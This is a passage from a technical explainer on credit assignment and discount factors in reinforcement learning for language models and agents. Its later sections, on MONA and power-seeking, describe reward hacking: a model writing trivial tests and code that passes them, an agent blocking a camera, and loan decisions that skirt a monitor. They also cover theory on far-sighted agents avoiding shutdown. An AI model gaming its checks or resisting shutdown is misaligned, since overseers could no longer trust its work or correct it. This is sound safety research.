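If two of eight responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct responses get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. GRPO applies each response's advantage to every token in it. It works like REINFORCE with the group's average reward in place of a critic, which avoids training a second network.

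If a response contains a good idea and then an arithmetic slip in the last line, GRPO makes both less likely. This problem partly averages out over many responses, because the good idea appears more often in correct responses than in wrong ones. But the signal is noisy, like the full return in the key-and-door task, and it gets noisier as responses get longer. GRPO also provides no training signal from a prompt when the responses are all correct or all wrong, since every advantage is then zero.

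Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, get finer credit from the same responses. Responses to one prompt often begin with the same words and then diverge. Their method, TEMPO, sets the value of a shared beginning to the average reward of all the responses that start that way, and adds the resulting TD error to GRPO's signal:

Â = [R − mean + V(s′) − V(s)] / (standard deviation)

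Suppose four of eight responses start by factoring an equation and three of these are correct, while the other four start by guessing and one of these is correct. The value is 0.5 before the choice, 0.75 after factoring and 0.25 after guessing. In a wrong response that starts by factoring, the token for that choice gets an advantage of −0.5 instead of the −1 GRPO would give it. Tokens at which no responses diverge have a TD error of 0 and keep the advantage GRPO gives them.

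On MATH, a set of competition problems, the small model Qwen3-1.7B scored 87.0% when trained with TEMPO, compared with 82.4% with GRPO and 81.6% with PPO and a critic. Qwen3-4B scored 91.0%, 87.6% and 87.4% respectively. TEMPO's weakness is that it stops correcting a response once that response has diverged from all the others, which can happen early in a long response.

### Why λ = 0.95 fails over long responses

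PPO keeps the critic and usually computes advantages by generalised advantage estimation. With γ = 1, only λ reduces the weight of later TD errors. OpenAI Five used λ = 0.95, a common choice. At that value, a TD error 200 tokens later has a weight of 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004.

For example, suppose the critic predicts a 50% chance of success throughout a response that turns out to be correct. Every TD error is 0 except the last, which is 0.5. At λ = 1, every token gets an advantage of 0.5. At λ = 0.95, a token 200 places before the end gets 0.00002, so the model learns almost nothing about the start of its reasoning.

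As in the key-and-door task, an accurate critic would solve the problem, because its prediction would rise at the token where the model found the right approach. But *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (Gong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) points out that critics predict poorly in the middle of a response when the only reward comes at the end, so a low λ makes the advantage estimates depend on the critic where it is least reliable.

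Many designers therefore set λ = 1 and accept the noise. Any value slightly below 1 suits only responses of a certain length. For an error to keep half its weight, λ must be about 0.9965 over 200 tokens and about 0.99993 over 10,000. According to Gong and colleagues, the VAPO method (2025) raises λ for longer responses.

Gong and colleagues instead divide each response into segments and decay the trace by λ only when it crosses from one segment to the next. A new segment starts wherever the model wrote a token to which it had given a low probability. Such tokens often mark a new step in the argument. With λ = 0.95, if 200 tokens contain ten boundaries, an error at the end keeps a weight of 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60 at the beginning.

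They trained Qwen3-8B on 17,000 maths problems and tested it on four sets of competition problems. The average score was 41.0% with segments, 38.9% with a length-dependent λ and 38.8% with λ = 1. GRPO reached 38.1%, but this score comes from an earlier point in training because the training later became unstable. The length-dependent λ did better than segments on one of the four sets. The gain from segments is therefore modest, and setting λ close enough to 1 removes most of the problem with λ = 0.95.

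### Discounting for shorter reasoning

Training with γ = 1 gives models no incentive to be brief, and long reasoning is slow and expensive. A lower γ favours shorter responses, but the model may become less accurate as it learns to finish sooner.

Ayoub and colleagues prove that this needn't happen if γ is close enough to 1. Let p be the probability that a policy answers correctly, and L the average length of its correct responses. For γ near 1, the expected discounted reward is approximately

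p × [1 − (1−γ)(L−1)]

As γ approaches 1, the length term shrinks towards zero, so any difference in accuracy outweighs it. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore has the highest accuracy available and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct responses on average.

In the following example, each policy always writes responses of the same length. The last three columns give its expected reward.

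| Policy | γ = 1 | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% correct, 300 tokens | 0.90 | 0.873 | 0.667 |
| 90% correct, 200 tokens | 0.90 | 0.882 | 0.738 |
| 85% correct, 100 tokens | 0.85 | 0.842 | 0.770 |

At γ = 1 the first two policies tie. At γ = 0.9999 the 200-token policy is best, as the theorem implies, but at γ = 0.999 the less accurate policy is best. The best policy changes at about γ = 0.9994.

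A designer can't calculate this threshold for a real model, so Ayoub and colleagues search for it. They train with several values of γ and keep the one that gives the shortest responses without lowering accuracy on the training problems. The reward for a whole response is

R = γᴷ × (reward for correctness) + (reward for correct formatting)

where K counts only the tokens in the reasoning part. When they discounted the entire response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The model sometimes left out the tags that the checking program needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers.

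Ayoub and colleagues trained with GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose every response in a group is correct, half of them with 100 reasoning tokens and half with 200. The rewards are 0.990 and 0.980 at γ = 0.9999, and 0.905 and 0.819 at γ = 0.999, but the advantages are +1 and −1 in both cases. On problems that the model always solves, the push towards brevity is therefore about equally strong at any γ below 1. This may be one reason why they also needed a penalty for moving too far from a recent copy of the model. They write that a policy that changes too fast can learn to stop early and forget how to reason.

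The table gives accuracy and average length on test problems, without and with discounting.

| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
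| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, OlympiadBench | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

Responses became 13% to 37% shorter in these tests, and accuracy hardly changed in most of them. The gain on AIME is weak evidence, because a year's competition has only 30 problems. Ayoub and colleagues chose γ so that training accuracy would not fall, so these results show that a suitable γ exists for each model, but not that every γ near 1 works. When they varied γ with another model, Qwen3 1.7B, lower values kept shortening the responses but reduced accuracy.

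### When discounting makes a model give up too early

Eight months earlier, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, had found that discounting was clearly harmful. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the long reasoning of a stronger model, then trained it using PPO with λ = 1 and allowed responses of up to 14,336 tokens.

Yeo and colleagues used a correctness reward that depended on the length of the response. A correct answer earned from 2 for a very short response down to 1 for a very long one. A wrong answer earned from −10 for a very short response up to 0 for a very long one, so that the model would think longer about problems it was likely to get wrong. After enough training, the model exploited this by filling its responses with repetition, so they subtracted 0.05 for every token in a repeated passage.

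They expected the two parts to need different discount factors, so they gave each its own:

Âₜ = Σ γ_cᵏ × (correctness reward k tokens later) + Σ γ_pᵏ × (repetition penalty k tokens later) − V(sₜ)

A lower γ_p concentrates the repetition penalty on the tokens that caused it. Suppose a response ends with 1,000 repeated tokens. At γ_p = 1, the penalties add up to −50 for every earlier token, including sound reasoning thousands of tokens before the repetition, while a correct answer earns at most 2. At γ_p = 0.999, a token 3,000 places before the repetition receives only −1.6, and at γ_p = 0.99 it receives almost nothing.

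The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH-500 (a selection of problems from MATH), AIME 2024, and TheoremQA (a set of university-level science questions).

| γ for correctness | γ for repetition | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before reinforcement learning | | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 |
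| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5 | 2.1 | 19.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 |

Lowering the discount factor γ for the correctness reward from 1 to 0.999 reduced every score, and at 0.99 the model did worse than before reinforcement learning. For the repetition penalty, 0.999 was best on MATH-500, TheoremQA and a fourth test, which covered general knowledge, but not on AIME. At 0.99, part or all of the gain disappeared. These results support only a slight reduction in γ for the repetition penalty, although Yeo and colleagues conclude that a low value suits it.

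When γ for the correctness reward was lower, the model also wrote "alternatively" more often and dropped one approach after another without following any through. Yeo and colleagues suggest that only the tokens shortly before a correct answer received much reward, so the model undervalued the earlier steps that made the answer possible.

### Why the two results differ

Ayoub and colleagues discount the score of the whole response, and GRPO gives the first and last tokens the same credit. Yeo and colleagues discount the reward separately for each token, according to its distance from the end of the response. In a correct response of T tokens, the return from token t is γᵀ⁻ᵗ times the reward. At γ = 0.999, the first token of a 5,000-token response gets less than 1% of the credit of the last.

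The factor γᵗ, which most policy gradient code leaves out, explains this difference. If it were included, every token would get the same credit, since γᵗ × γᵀ⁻ᵗ = γᵀ, and a longer response would get less in total. The recipe of Ayoub and colleagues does this for the reasoning tokens. The formula that Yeo and colleagues use has no γᵗ, so their training gives early reasoning less credit than later reasoning, which the discounted objective doesn't call for. The theorem about accuracy and length applies to policies that are optimal for that objective, but not necessarily to a model trained with a different update.

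The strength of the discount also differs. At γ = 0.999, a correct answer keeps 84% of its value after 170 tokens and 80% after 218, so the model gains only a little by being brief on grade-school problems. On hard problems, where an answer can take 5,000 tokens, it keeps 0.7%. Ayoub and colleagues also adjusted γ until it did no harm in training, while Yeo and colleagues tried two fixed values below 1.

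The rewards also differ. If they are 0 and 1, discounting can only favour shorter responses, but a penalty shrinks the later it comes. Seen from the first token at γ = 0.999, a penalty of 5 counts as 1.8 after 1,000 tokens and as 0.7 after 2,000. With the negative rewards that Yeo and colleagues used, discounting therefore favours longer responses when the model's answer is likely to be wrong.

The two experiments also used different models and algorithms, so they can't show which of these differences matters most. Training the same model twice at the same γ, once with each kind of discounting, would settle it. Until someone does this, the safest reading is that discounting can shorten reasoning without hurting performance if it applies to the whole response and is weak relative to the response's length. In their June 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues still describe this use of γ as largely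 unexplored. Most designers who want shorter responses keep γ at 1 and subtract an explicit penalty for length.

### Credit for each turn

When a model works with tools, the turn is a more natural unit of credit than the token, because each turn has a visible result and a task takes dozens of turns but many thousands of tokens. Under GRPO, though, one wrong command in the third turn lowers the probability of every sensible turn after it.

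Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, use the fact that a program often decides whether the agent has succeeded by running a list of checks. In one of their examples, a user asks the agent to move the wake-up alarm to 6:00 and switch off the other two alarms, which gives three checks. An agent that changes the time and switches off one alarm has failed, and GRPO treats it like an agent that did nothing. ProCredit reruns the checks after each turn and rewards the change in the share that pass:

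reward for turn t = 0.5 × (share passed after turn t − share passed before it)

The agent therefore gets 0.17 as soon as it changes the time, and another 0.17 each time it switches off an alarm. It gets nothing for reading the list of alarms, and loses 0.17 if it undoes a correct change. It still gets 1 at the end for full success. RUDDER works the same way, except that it rewards changes in a network's prediction. ProCredit measures progress directly, so it needs no prediction, but it works only where the checks make sense before the task is finished.

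The credit for a turn has two parts. One compares the attempt's total score with the scores of other attempts at the same task, as in GRPO. The other is the return from that turn onwards minus the average of these returns over all turns in the group of attempts. With γ = 1, the credit for one turn exceeds the credit for the next by exactly the earlier turn's progress reward, for example 0.17 for changing the time.

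The extra rewards could change what is best for the agent. Ma and colleagues prove that they don't if the agent can complete the task every time, because any successful attempt scores at least 1 more than any failed one. If the agent can't always succeed, it may trade some chance of full success for more partial progress.

Ma and colleagues tested ProCredit on AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web applications in which programs check whether the agent has done what the user asked. They trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes, with three runs for each setting. At every size, models trained with ProCredit completed more of the standard test tasks than those trained with GRPO, by 5.2 percentage points for the smallest model and 3.7 for the largest. Adding the final progress to GRPO's score, without identifying the turn in which it happened, brought no consistent gain, so the benefit comes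 from the timing of the credit and not only from a more detailed score.

### The length tax

ProCredit uses γ = 1, and Ma and colleagues argue that any lower value penalizes long attempts. Adding a turn that changes nothing delays every later reward by one turn. This lowers the return from each earlier turn by 1−γ times the discounted value of those rewards, or 5% of that value at γ = 0.95. The reduction is the same whether the extra turn was idle or a careful check that prevented a mistake.

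Suppose two attempts at the same task both succeed, one after 5 turns and the other after 20, and each receives a single reward of 1 in its last turn. The credit below for each turn is its return minus the average return over all 25 turns.

| | 5 turns | 20 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Return from the first turn, γ = 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Average return over the attempt, γ = 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Credit for the first turn, γ = 0.95 | +0.12 | −0.32 |
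| Return from every turn, γ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Credit for every turn, γ = 1 | 0 | 0 |

At γ = 0.95, each of the first twelve turns of the longer attempt gets negative credit even though the attempt succeeded, so the agent learns to avoid those turns. At γ = 1, the agent learns no preference between the two attempts.

Whether the preference for 5 turns is a mistake depends on how reliable each approach is. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time with 5 turns and 90% of the time with 20, the shorter approach is worth 0.49 at γ = 0.95 and the longer one 0.34. The longer approach is better only if γ is above about 0.973. This is again a choice between a small reward soon and a large reward later, except that the later reward is more likely instead of larger.

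Ma and colleagues tested whether discounting favored shorter attempts in their training data. They compared the average credit per turn within every group in which all attempts had succeeded. At γ = 0.95, the shortest attempt had the highest credit in 92% to 94% of these groups. When they recalculated the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1, that share fell to between 5% and 16%.

They also ran GiGPO, a method that Feng and colleagues proposed in 2025 with a default γ of 0.95. GiGPO groups the points where different attempts at a task reached the same state, and compares the returns from there. For example, if two attempts have found the right alarm, the one that later succeeds gets positive credit for its next turn and the other gets negative credit. This needs no extra checks, but it works only when states recur. In this experiment, GiGPO received the same progress rewards as ProCredit,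 and two states counted as the same if they passed the same checks. The table gives the percentage of standard test tasks completed, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

| Method | 4 billion | 9 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| ProCredit, γ = 0.95 | 68.5 | 68.2 | 65.1 |
| ProCredit, γ = 1 | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| GiGPO, γ = 0.95 | 64.5 | 69.8 | 57.0 |
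| GiGPO, γ = 1 | 64.7 | 75.3 | 74.4 |

Raising γ to 1 improved ProCredit by 3, 10 and 14 points. The gain for the smallest model is about as large as the variation between runs, but the gains for the other two are clear. GiGPO gained almost nothing on the smallest model and 17 points on the largest. With γ = 0.95, both methods did worse than plain GRPO on the two larger models, so a poor discount factor more than cancelled the benefit of finer credit assignment.

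The discounted agents took fewer turns. On hard tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model's average fell from 31 turns to 24, and its success rate fell from 19% to 10%. On medium tasks, its success rate fell from 79% to 65%. Ma and colleagues conclude that discounting removed turns that the harder tasks required and did little harm on easy ones, but this model's success rate on easy tasks also fell, from 95% to 89%.

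The penalty on longer attempts may not explain the whole drop in performance. Like Yeo and colleagues, Ma and colleagues discount from each turn onwards without the factor γᵗ, so in a 31-turn attempt the first turn gets only about a fifth of the last turn's credit for the final reward. Another of their experiments helps to separate the two causes. They discounted only in groups where every attempt had succeeded, which mainly favours the shortest attempt. This lowered the 9-billion-parameter model's score by 4.5 points, compared with 10 when they discounted everywhere, and the 35-billion-parameter model's by 4.3, compared with 13.5. The rest of the drop came from groups that included failures, in which the agent most needs to learn which early turns mattered. These results are strong evidence against discounting from each turn at 0.95, but they don't rule out a mild discount on the whole attempt's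 score, which Ma and colleagues did not test.

The γ of 0.95 applies per turn, whereas the 0.999 that did harm in the experiments with single responses applied per token. If a turn has 500 tokens, 0.95 per turn equals about 0.9999 per token, which is weaker discounting than 0.999.

### Letting the model point out its important turns

In many tasks, a program can't check the agent's progress along the way. In a long web search, for example, nothing confirms that the agent is getting closer until it gives its answer. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lets the model judge which of its turns were important, then corrects this judgement by comparing attempts.

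Long searches produce more text than a model can handle, so as the model nears its limit, it replaces the earlier turns with a summary. Self-Credit requires this summary to cite the turns that supplied important evidence. It then calculates each turn's advantage by multiplying the attempt's GRPO advantage by a weight. The weight is 1 for turns the model didn't cite, and for cited turns it depends on how other attempts at the same question went. Two searches count as the same turn if they returned mostly the same documents.

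| Who cited a matching turn | Weight in a successful attempt | Weight in a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| At least two successful attempts, no failed ones | largest | does not occur |
| Both successful and failed attempts | 1 | 1 |
| At least two failed attempts, no successful ones | does not occur | usually above 1 |
| Only this attempt | above 1 | 1 |

The comparison between successful and failed attempts is included because a model that rewards its own citations could cite everything. A search that every attempt cites gets no extra credit.

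The weights are never negative, so they can't change the sign of the credit. A good search in a failed attempt still becomes less likely, as it does under GRPO. ProCredit and TEMPO can soften or reverse this penalty because they add a separate term for the individual step.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions whose answers require many searches in a fixed collection of documents.

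| Method | Qwen3-8B, correct | Turns | Qwen3-32B, correct | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.7% | 10.8 | 33.3% | 13.2 |
| GiGPO | 26.1% | 6.7 | 38.2% | 10.9 |
| Summaries with equal credit (SUPO) | 32.1% | 13.4 | 36.9% | 40.8 |
| Self-Credit | 40.6% | 37.9 | 47.0% | 39.4 |

Part of the advantage over GRPO comes from the summaries, which let the agent search for longer. SUPO is a fairer comparison because it also has summaries but gives every turn the same credit. Self-Credit still beats it by 8.5 and 10.1 points. The test has only 83 questions, so each is worth 1.2 points.

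GiGPO's agents took the fewest turns at both model sizes, as expected from a method that normally discounts future rewards. The larger model also scored better than the larger model trained with GRPO. The smaller model stopped after fewer than seven turns on average and never opened a document that contained the answer.

Yin and colleagues removed parts of Self-Credit and found that the citations alone aren't enough. Qwen3-8B scored 28.9% when they strengthened the credit of all cited turns in successful attempts without comparing attempts. It scored 27.7% when they kept the comparison but applied it to every turn, and 32.5% when they applied it to randomly chosen turns. Removing the extra penalty for turns cited only by failed attempts lowered the score most, to 26.5%, because the model kept searching instead of committing to an answer.

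The method measures which turns correlate with success, rather than which turns caused it. If successful attempts share a habit that didn't help them succeed, such as opening with a certain search, that search still gets extra credit. ProCredit avoids this error because it observes what each turn changed, but it gives no direct reward to a turn that only gathers information. Search agents mostly gather information, so for their tasks correlation may be the only evidence available, even though it is less certain.

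## Agents trained on the next step only

Methods that carry credit back to earlier turns are useful when the final reward measures what the designer wants. When it doesn't, they also help the agent learn to get a high reward through behaviour the designer would reject, which is called reward hacking. The agent that circles for 0.1 per step instead of finishing its task is a simple example. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) observes that agents get better at finding flaws in their rewards as they become more capable.

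*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hacks that take one step from hacks that take several. A chatbot that flatters a user to get a good rating needs only one action. A multi-step hack needs at least two actions, none of which is enough on its own. For example, a programming agent could write tests that are too easy and then write bad code that passes them.

An agent gains nothing from writing easy tests until it writes the code, so it learns to write them only if training passes some of the later reward back to the earlier step. Ordinary training does this through full returns, eligibility traces, bootstrapped values or equal credit for every token. An algorithm that assigns credit well will give the easy tests some of the credit for the high score, because they helped cause it.

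Designers usually correct the reward once they notice a hack. Multi-step hacks are harder to notice because each step may look harmless and an early step can corrupt the evaluation of a later one.

### Replacing later rewards with approval

Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, cut the connection between later rewards and earlier actions. Their method is called MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The agent trains with γ = 0, so each action gets credit only for what it earns at that step. To keep the agent from being short-sighted, an overseer judges how useful each action is likely to be later on and adds this judgement to the reward:

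training reward = r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The overseer can be a person, a model trained on people's judgements, or a fixed formula. Its approval must not depend on what happens after the action.

In the engine problem, a myopic manager never replaces an old engine, because keeping it earns 0.2 and replacing it costs 0.5. Suppose an overseer who knows the business adds an approval reward to each action, equal to 0.9 times the value of the state it leads to. Replacing the engine then earns 4.31 and keeping it earns 4.08, the same values as for a manager with γ = 0.9, so the myopic manager replaces it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with this ideal approval, MONA finds the best policy for the original task. If the approval is instead based on the values of an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

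The sum has the same form as the TD learning target, r + γV(s′). But a TD learner adjusts V to fit later rewards, so those rewards eventually affect the credit for earlier actions, even when λ = 0. In MONA, later rewards never affect that credit, because the approval doesn't depend on them. Lowering λ slows the spread of credit for a hack to earlier actions, while setting γ to 0 stops it.

Farquhar and colleagues state this as a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could get a better score by controlling it. To find these incentives, they draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The agent has a control incentive over anything on a path from its action to a reward that counts towards its objective. In ordinary training, the action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and all the rewards along the way count, so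 the agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward. Under MONA, only the present reward and the approval count, so the incentive covers those two and the state that the action leads to directly.

The agent still has an incentive to manipulate the approval, for example by making a bad action look promising. The theorem also depends on the diagram being correct. If the overseer looks at later results before approving, a new path connects those results to the agent's objective, and the theorem no longer applies.

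### An agent that writes its own tests

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a two-turn programming task. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads a problem and writes ten tests for it, each with an input and the correct output. It then writes a program to solve the problem. The researchers collected 1,149 problems and used 649 for training. The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

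After the first turn, another language model rates whether the tests are valid and correct, and this rating counts a tenth as much as the main reward. The main reward comes after the second turn and is the share of the agent's own tests that its program passes, minus a small penalty for long code. Nobody checks whether the tests cover the whole problem. Ordinary training and MONA use the same rewards, but MONA doesn't credit the tests for the program's score.

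For example, suppose varied tests get a rating of 0.9 and trivial ones 0.8, while the program passes 70% of the varied tests and all of the trivial ones.

| | Varied tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Reward for the program | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Credit for the tests in ordinary training (γ = 1) | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Credit for the tests under MONA (γ = 0) | 0.09 | 0.08 |

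With these numbers, trivial tests are the better choice at any γ above about 0.03, so a moderately low discount factor would not prevent the hack.

After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training was hacking consistently. When asked to sort a list, it wrote ten identical tests using an already sorted list, then a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it wrote programs that always returned the same value. The MONA model instead called the standard sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, MONA earned less training reward but scored higher on a separate set of thorough tests.

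The rater probably mattered to this result. In Filan's interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, says that the rater had instructions to judge only correctness but probably also gave more thorough tests higher ratings. If it had rated trivial tests just as highly, MONA would have given the model no reason to avoid them, and the result would have depended on which tests the model tended to write at the start. The team did not try a rater that judged correctness alone. The experiment shows that γ = 0 removes the reward for preparing a hack, but the overseer must still rate the good plan at least slightly higher.

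In a second experiment, with simulated loan applications, the agent given ordinary training made decisions that depended on the applicant's nationality despite a monitor meant to prevent this, while the decisions of the agent trained with MONA did not.

### The camera and the boxes

The Camera Dropbox experiment uses a 4×4 grid with two boxes, a hole in one corner and a camera pointed at the hole. The agent gains 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designer wants only one box in the hole, so the run ends as soon as the camera detects a box falling in. But if the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, the run continues after a box falls in, and the agent can push both boxes into the hole.

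Farquhar and colleagues used the calculated values of a policy that does what the designer wants as the approval. They then trained agents with PPO and averaged the results over ten runs. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final figures from the data they released.

| Training | Pushed both boxes in | Pushed one box in, as intended | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
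| MONA | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

MONA could have produced this result merely by keeping the agent from discovering the hack. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues started training with an agent that already blocked the camera every time. Under MONA, the agent stopped doing so in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the intended behaviour.

### Between one step and the whole run

MONA can also train the agent on the sum of the next M rewards, where M is small, plus the overseer's approval of the state that follows. This is an n-step return with the overseer's approval in place of the learned value estimate at the end.

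Farquhar and colleagues varied M in the grid, using exact calculation instead of PPO. With accurate approval, the agent did what the designer wanted at short horizons, but blocked the camera more often as the horizon grew. When they added random errors to the approval, agents with very short horizons often failed to push in any box. A somewhat longer horizon fixed this, and even with large errors the agent performed well without hacking over a range of horizons. Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked less than an agent given very inaccurate approval.

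The more steps a hack takes, the longer the horizon can be before hacking appears. In another version of the grid, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera, and hacking appeared only at longer horizons when it needed more boxes. But a designer who doesn't know what the hack is can't know how many steps it takes.

A discount factor reduces the weight of distant rewards, while a fixed horizon of M steps excludes every reward beyond it. Suppose the intended route brings a reward at step 5, and the hack brings rewards of equal size at steps 12 and 18. Ignoring the small penalty per step, the hack is better when γ⁷ + γ¹³ > 1, which holds for γ above about 0.93. Below that value the agent prefers the intended route, though a larger reward at the end of the hack could still outweigh the discount. With a horizon of ten steps, the agent ignores both of the hack's rewards, however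 large they are.

An agent with a strict horizon can still learn a longer hack if the first steps happen to earn high rewards by themselves, because it then only has to discover the rest. More foresight also doesn't always lead to higher rewards. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Looking slightly further ahead can make the result worse, as it can at the fork where the agent turns left, then right, then left again as γ rises.

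### What the overseer may look at

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model can write good tests and then a program that recognizes each test input and returns the expected answer. The model sometimes did this, and the penalty for long code was meant to discourage it. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are easier to detect because the overseer has to understand only one action at a time. That advantage depends on the designer choosing steps small enough for the overseer to judge.

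Approval that draws on actual results is more informative, but it also makes reward hacking possible again. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways for the overseer to form its approval, from the safest to the least safe.

| Basis for the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| How much the action would help if the overseer finished the task | Rules out plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| How useful the action looks if the agent carries on | The overseer may misjudge it |
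| A forecast by a better predictor, such as a prediction market | The forecast may include gains from a hack |
| The result when the overseer finishes the task in a simulation | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| The result when the agent finishes the task in a simulation | Rewards any hack that works in the simulation |
| The real result | The same as ordinary training |

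The main experiments used the second kind. In another test, a fixed copy of the model finished the task and its score served as the approval. Hacking returned even though γ was still 0, because the agent learned to influence what the copy would do.

MONA can also lower performance, since the agent has no reason to learn a good plan that the overseer doesn't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought the move was a mistake, so MONA would probably not have learned it. Filan replies that the experts watching soon took the move seriously, and that people can often appreciate a move they would never have found. Filan suggests training a Go program with a strong amateur's judgement as approval and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur. This would measure the loss in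 performance directly. The experiments so far don't do this, because their rewards were faulty and MONA therefore did better on the real task.

The approval in the grid came from a policy that already solved the task. In practice, a designer would have to learn the approval from examples. Heath trained simple classifiers to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to the hack, and used the difference between the two probabilities as approval. None of the resulting agents hacked, but the best one achieved the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of cases, compared with 99.9% with ideal approval.

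This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained the best agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. An agent that usually fails to push in even one box has little opportunity to push in two. With longer training, it might learn either the task or the hack.

MONA's results with language models come from Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks, and there seem to be no published tests on larger models. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), which proposes a different remedy, leaves multi-turn hacks to future work.

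### Long horizons and keeping options open

A more general argument also supports limiting an agent's foresight. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal for a far-sighted agent to keep its options open. Such an agent would tend to avoid being switched off, because being off would prevent it from reaching most states.

A small example shows how this depends on γ. An agent can go left, where it is switched off for good, or right into a hall. From the hall it chooses one of three rooms and stays there. Each of the five places, including being switched off, gives its own fixed reward per step, drawn at random between 0 and 1. If L is the reward for being off, H the reward in the hall and M the highest of the three room rewards, the agent should go right when

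(1−γ)H + γM > L

H averages 1/2, and M averages 3/4 because it is the best of three draws. The probability that going right is better is 1/2 + γ/4. This is 50% at γ = 0 and 72.5% at γ = 0.9, and it approaches 75% as γ approaches 1. A myopic agent compares only the hall with being off, so the three rooms don't affect its choice.

"Most" refers to a count of possible reward functions. For any reward function, Turner and colleagues consider all the versions made by moving its rewards to different states. At least as many of these versions favour keeping options open as favour the opposite. Their result about reaching a larger choice of final states applies to agents that maximize average reward, which corresponds to γ close to 1.

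The theorem's implications for trained agents are much less clear. Designers don't pick rewards at random, and a high enough reward for shutting down on request makes shutting down optimal. The theorem is also about optimal policies, which trained agents often fail to reach. One-step Q-learning can abandon the best policy when information is hidden, and most policy gradient code doesn't follow the gradient of the discounted return. In 2022, Turner added that reward is a signal that changes a network during training, and that the trained network doesn't necessarily have reward as its goal.

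Turner and Prasad Tadepalli answered part of this in 2022 by extending the result to decision-makers that are not optimal, as long as changing a parameter can redirect them towards many different outcomes. Whether a given training method produces such a decision-maker is an empirical question. The theory supports the modest conclusion that more reward functions favour keeping options open when an agent has more foresight. Setting γ to 0 removes this incentive from the agent's own rewards, but an overseer can restore it by approving of actions that keep options open.

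### Whether myopic training makes a myopic agent

Setting γ to 0 gives an action credit only for its immediate reward, but it doesn't determine how the trained agent chooses its actions. For example, language models first learn to predict one token at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. A model may also have acquired long-term habits before MONA training, and MONA only ensures that later rewards don't reinforce them.

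Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that approval can reward long-term planning. In an example that Filan retells, an AI writes a book one paragraph at a time. The overseer expects the finished book to sell well, so they approve of the first paragraph, not realizing that the book would be propaganda for AI. Their approval rewards the first step of a harmful plan, even though the agent trains on one step at a time.

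Lindner accepts that such a policy could be optimal under MONA but thinks training is unlikely to find it, because each step would have to look better to the overseer than an honest alternative. An overseer who doesn't foresee the high sales gives the first paragraph no extra approval, and one who sees how the book would achieve them disapproves. MONA fails when the overseer can predict the good result but not the bad means. Lindner thinks this is rare for a person who imagines the steps one by one, but agrees that it could happen with a prediction market.

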